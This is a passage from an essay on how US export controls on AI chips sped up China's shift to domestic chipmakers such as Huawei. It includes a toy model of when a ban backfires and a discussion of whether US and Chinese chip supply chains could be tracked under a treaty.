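China wanted its own chip industry long before the US restricted AI chips in October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and announced self-sufficiency targets in 2015. But Chinese AI companies kept buying from Nvidia when they could. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia still had two-thirds of the Chinese market in 2024, when it could sell slower chips designed to comply with the rules. Its share fell most sharply after April 2025, when the US began to require a licence to export one of those chips, the H20.

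This timing suggests that the controls greatly hastened the shift. They gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept less convenient hardware, and Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, though he has an interest in blaming the controls.

The H200 shows that the US can't easily reverse China's shift to domestic chips. US controls first kept the H200 out of China. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it there, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips instead, the Associated Press reports in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). If US controls had been the only cause of the shift, Nvidia's sales should have recovered once the controls were relaxed. Chinese policy now sustains the shift too, and Chinese buyers have to consider that Washington could block sales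 again.

Yoon and colleagues studied this problem in a 2026 paper that Ansari summarises. They used game theory, which models how each side responds to the other's choices, and found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones let buyers keep getting round the rules. The most effective controls were in between, with targeted enforcement and compliance costs that companies could manage.

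A simple example, separate from their model, shows how strict controls could backfire. Suppose a country can import 2 million chips a year and makes 800,000 of its own. With free trade, domestic production grows 40% a year. A ban stops all imports but raises domestic production growth to 80% a year.

| Year | Chips available with imports | Chips available under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 million | 0.8 million |
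| 2 | 3.1 million | 1.4 million |
| 3 | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| 4 | 4.2 million | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 5.1 million | 8.4 million |

The ban reduces the country's chip supply for the first three years and increases it from the fourth. The total supplied since the start is higher with the ban only from the sixth year. A government that expected the next few years to be decisive might accept a larger supply later in exchange for a smaller one now.

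The result depends on whether domestic production can grow by 80% a year. Controls on lithography machines and memory are meant to prevent that, so they could make a ban on finished chips less likely to backfire. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* argues that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run and that any gap is unlikely to last. That is a reasonable reading of history, but the lead in EUV has already lasted for years, and those overseeing AI may need production to stay concentrated only long enough to start tracking.

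### Tracking two supply chains

If China succeeds in building its own supply chain for advanced chips, the world will have two concentrated supply chains. The US government could not order SMIC to report its production, but the Chinese government could. SMIC and a few other Chinese companies would be about as easy to inspect as TSMC and its suppliers, so a treaty that both countries supported could still track nearly all new chips from the factory.

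Getting the US and China to agree would be the difficult part. American inspectors would want to count dies in factories that China regards as strategic, and Chinese inspectors would want the same access to factories in Arizona and Taiwan. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each country would verify the other's enforcement. The longer China depends on foreign memory and chipmaking machines, the more the US can offer in exchange for access to Chinese factories.

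Without a treaty, an American register would miss chips that China makes for itself and any that it exports. Exports have been small because Chinese suppliers could not meet demand at home. That may be starting to change. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei plans to enter the South Korean market with clusters of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Based on the speed Huawei states, each cluster would match about 4,100 H100s. A South Korean company that bought three would have more computing power than the 10,000 GPUs at the bottom of Barnett's range for a frontier training run, and none of the chips would appear in TSMC's records.
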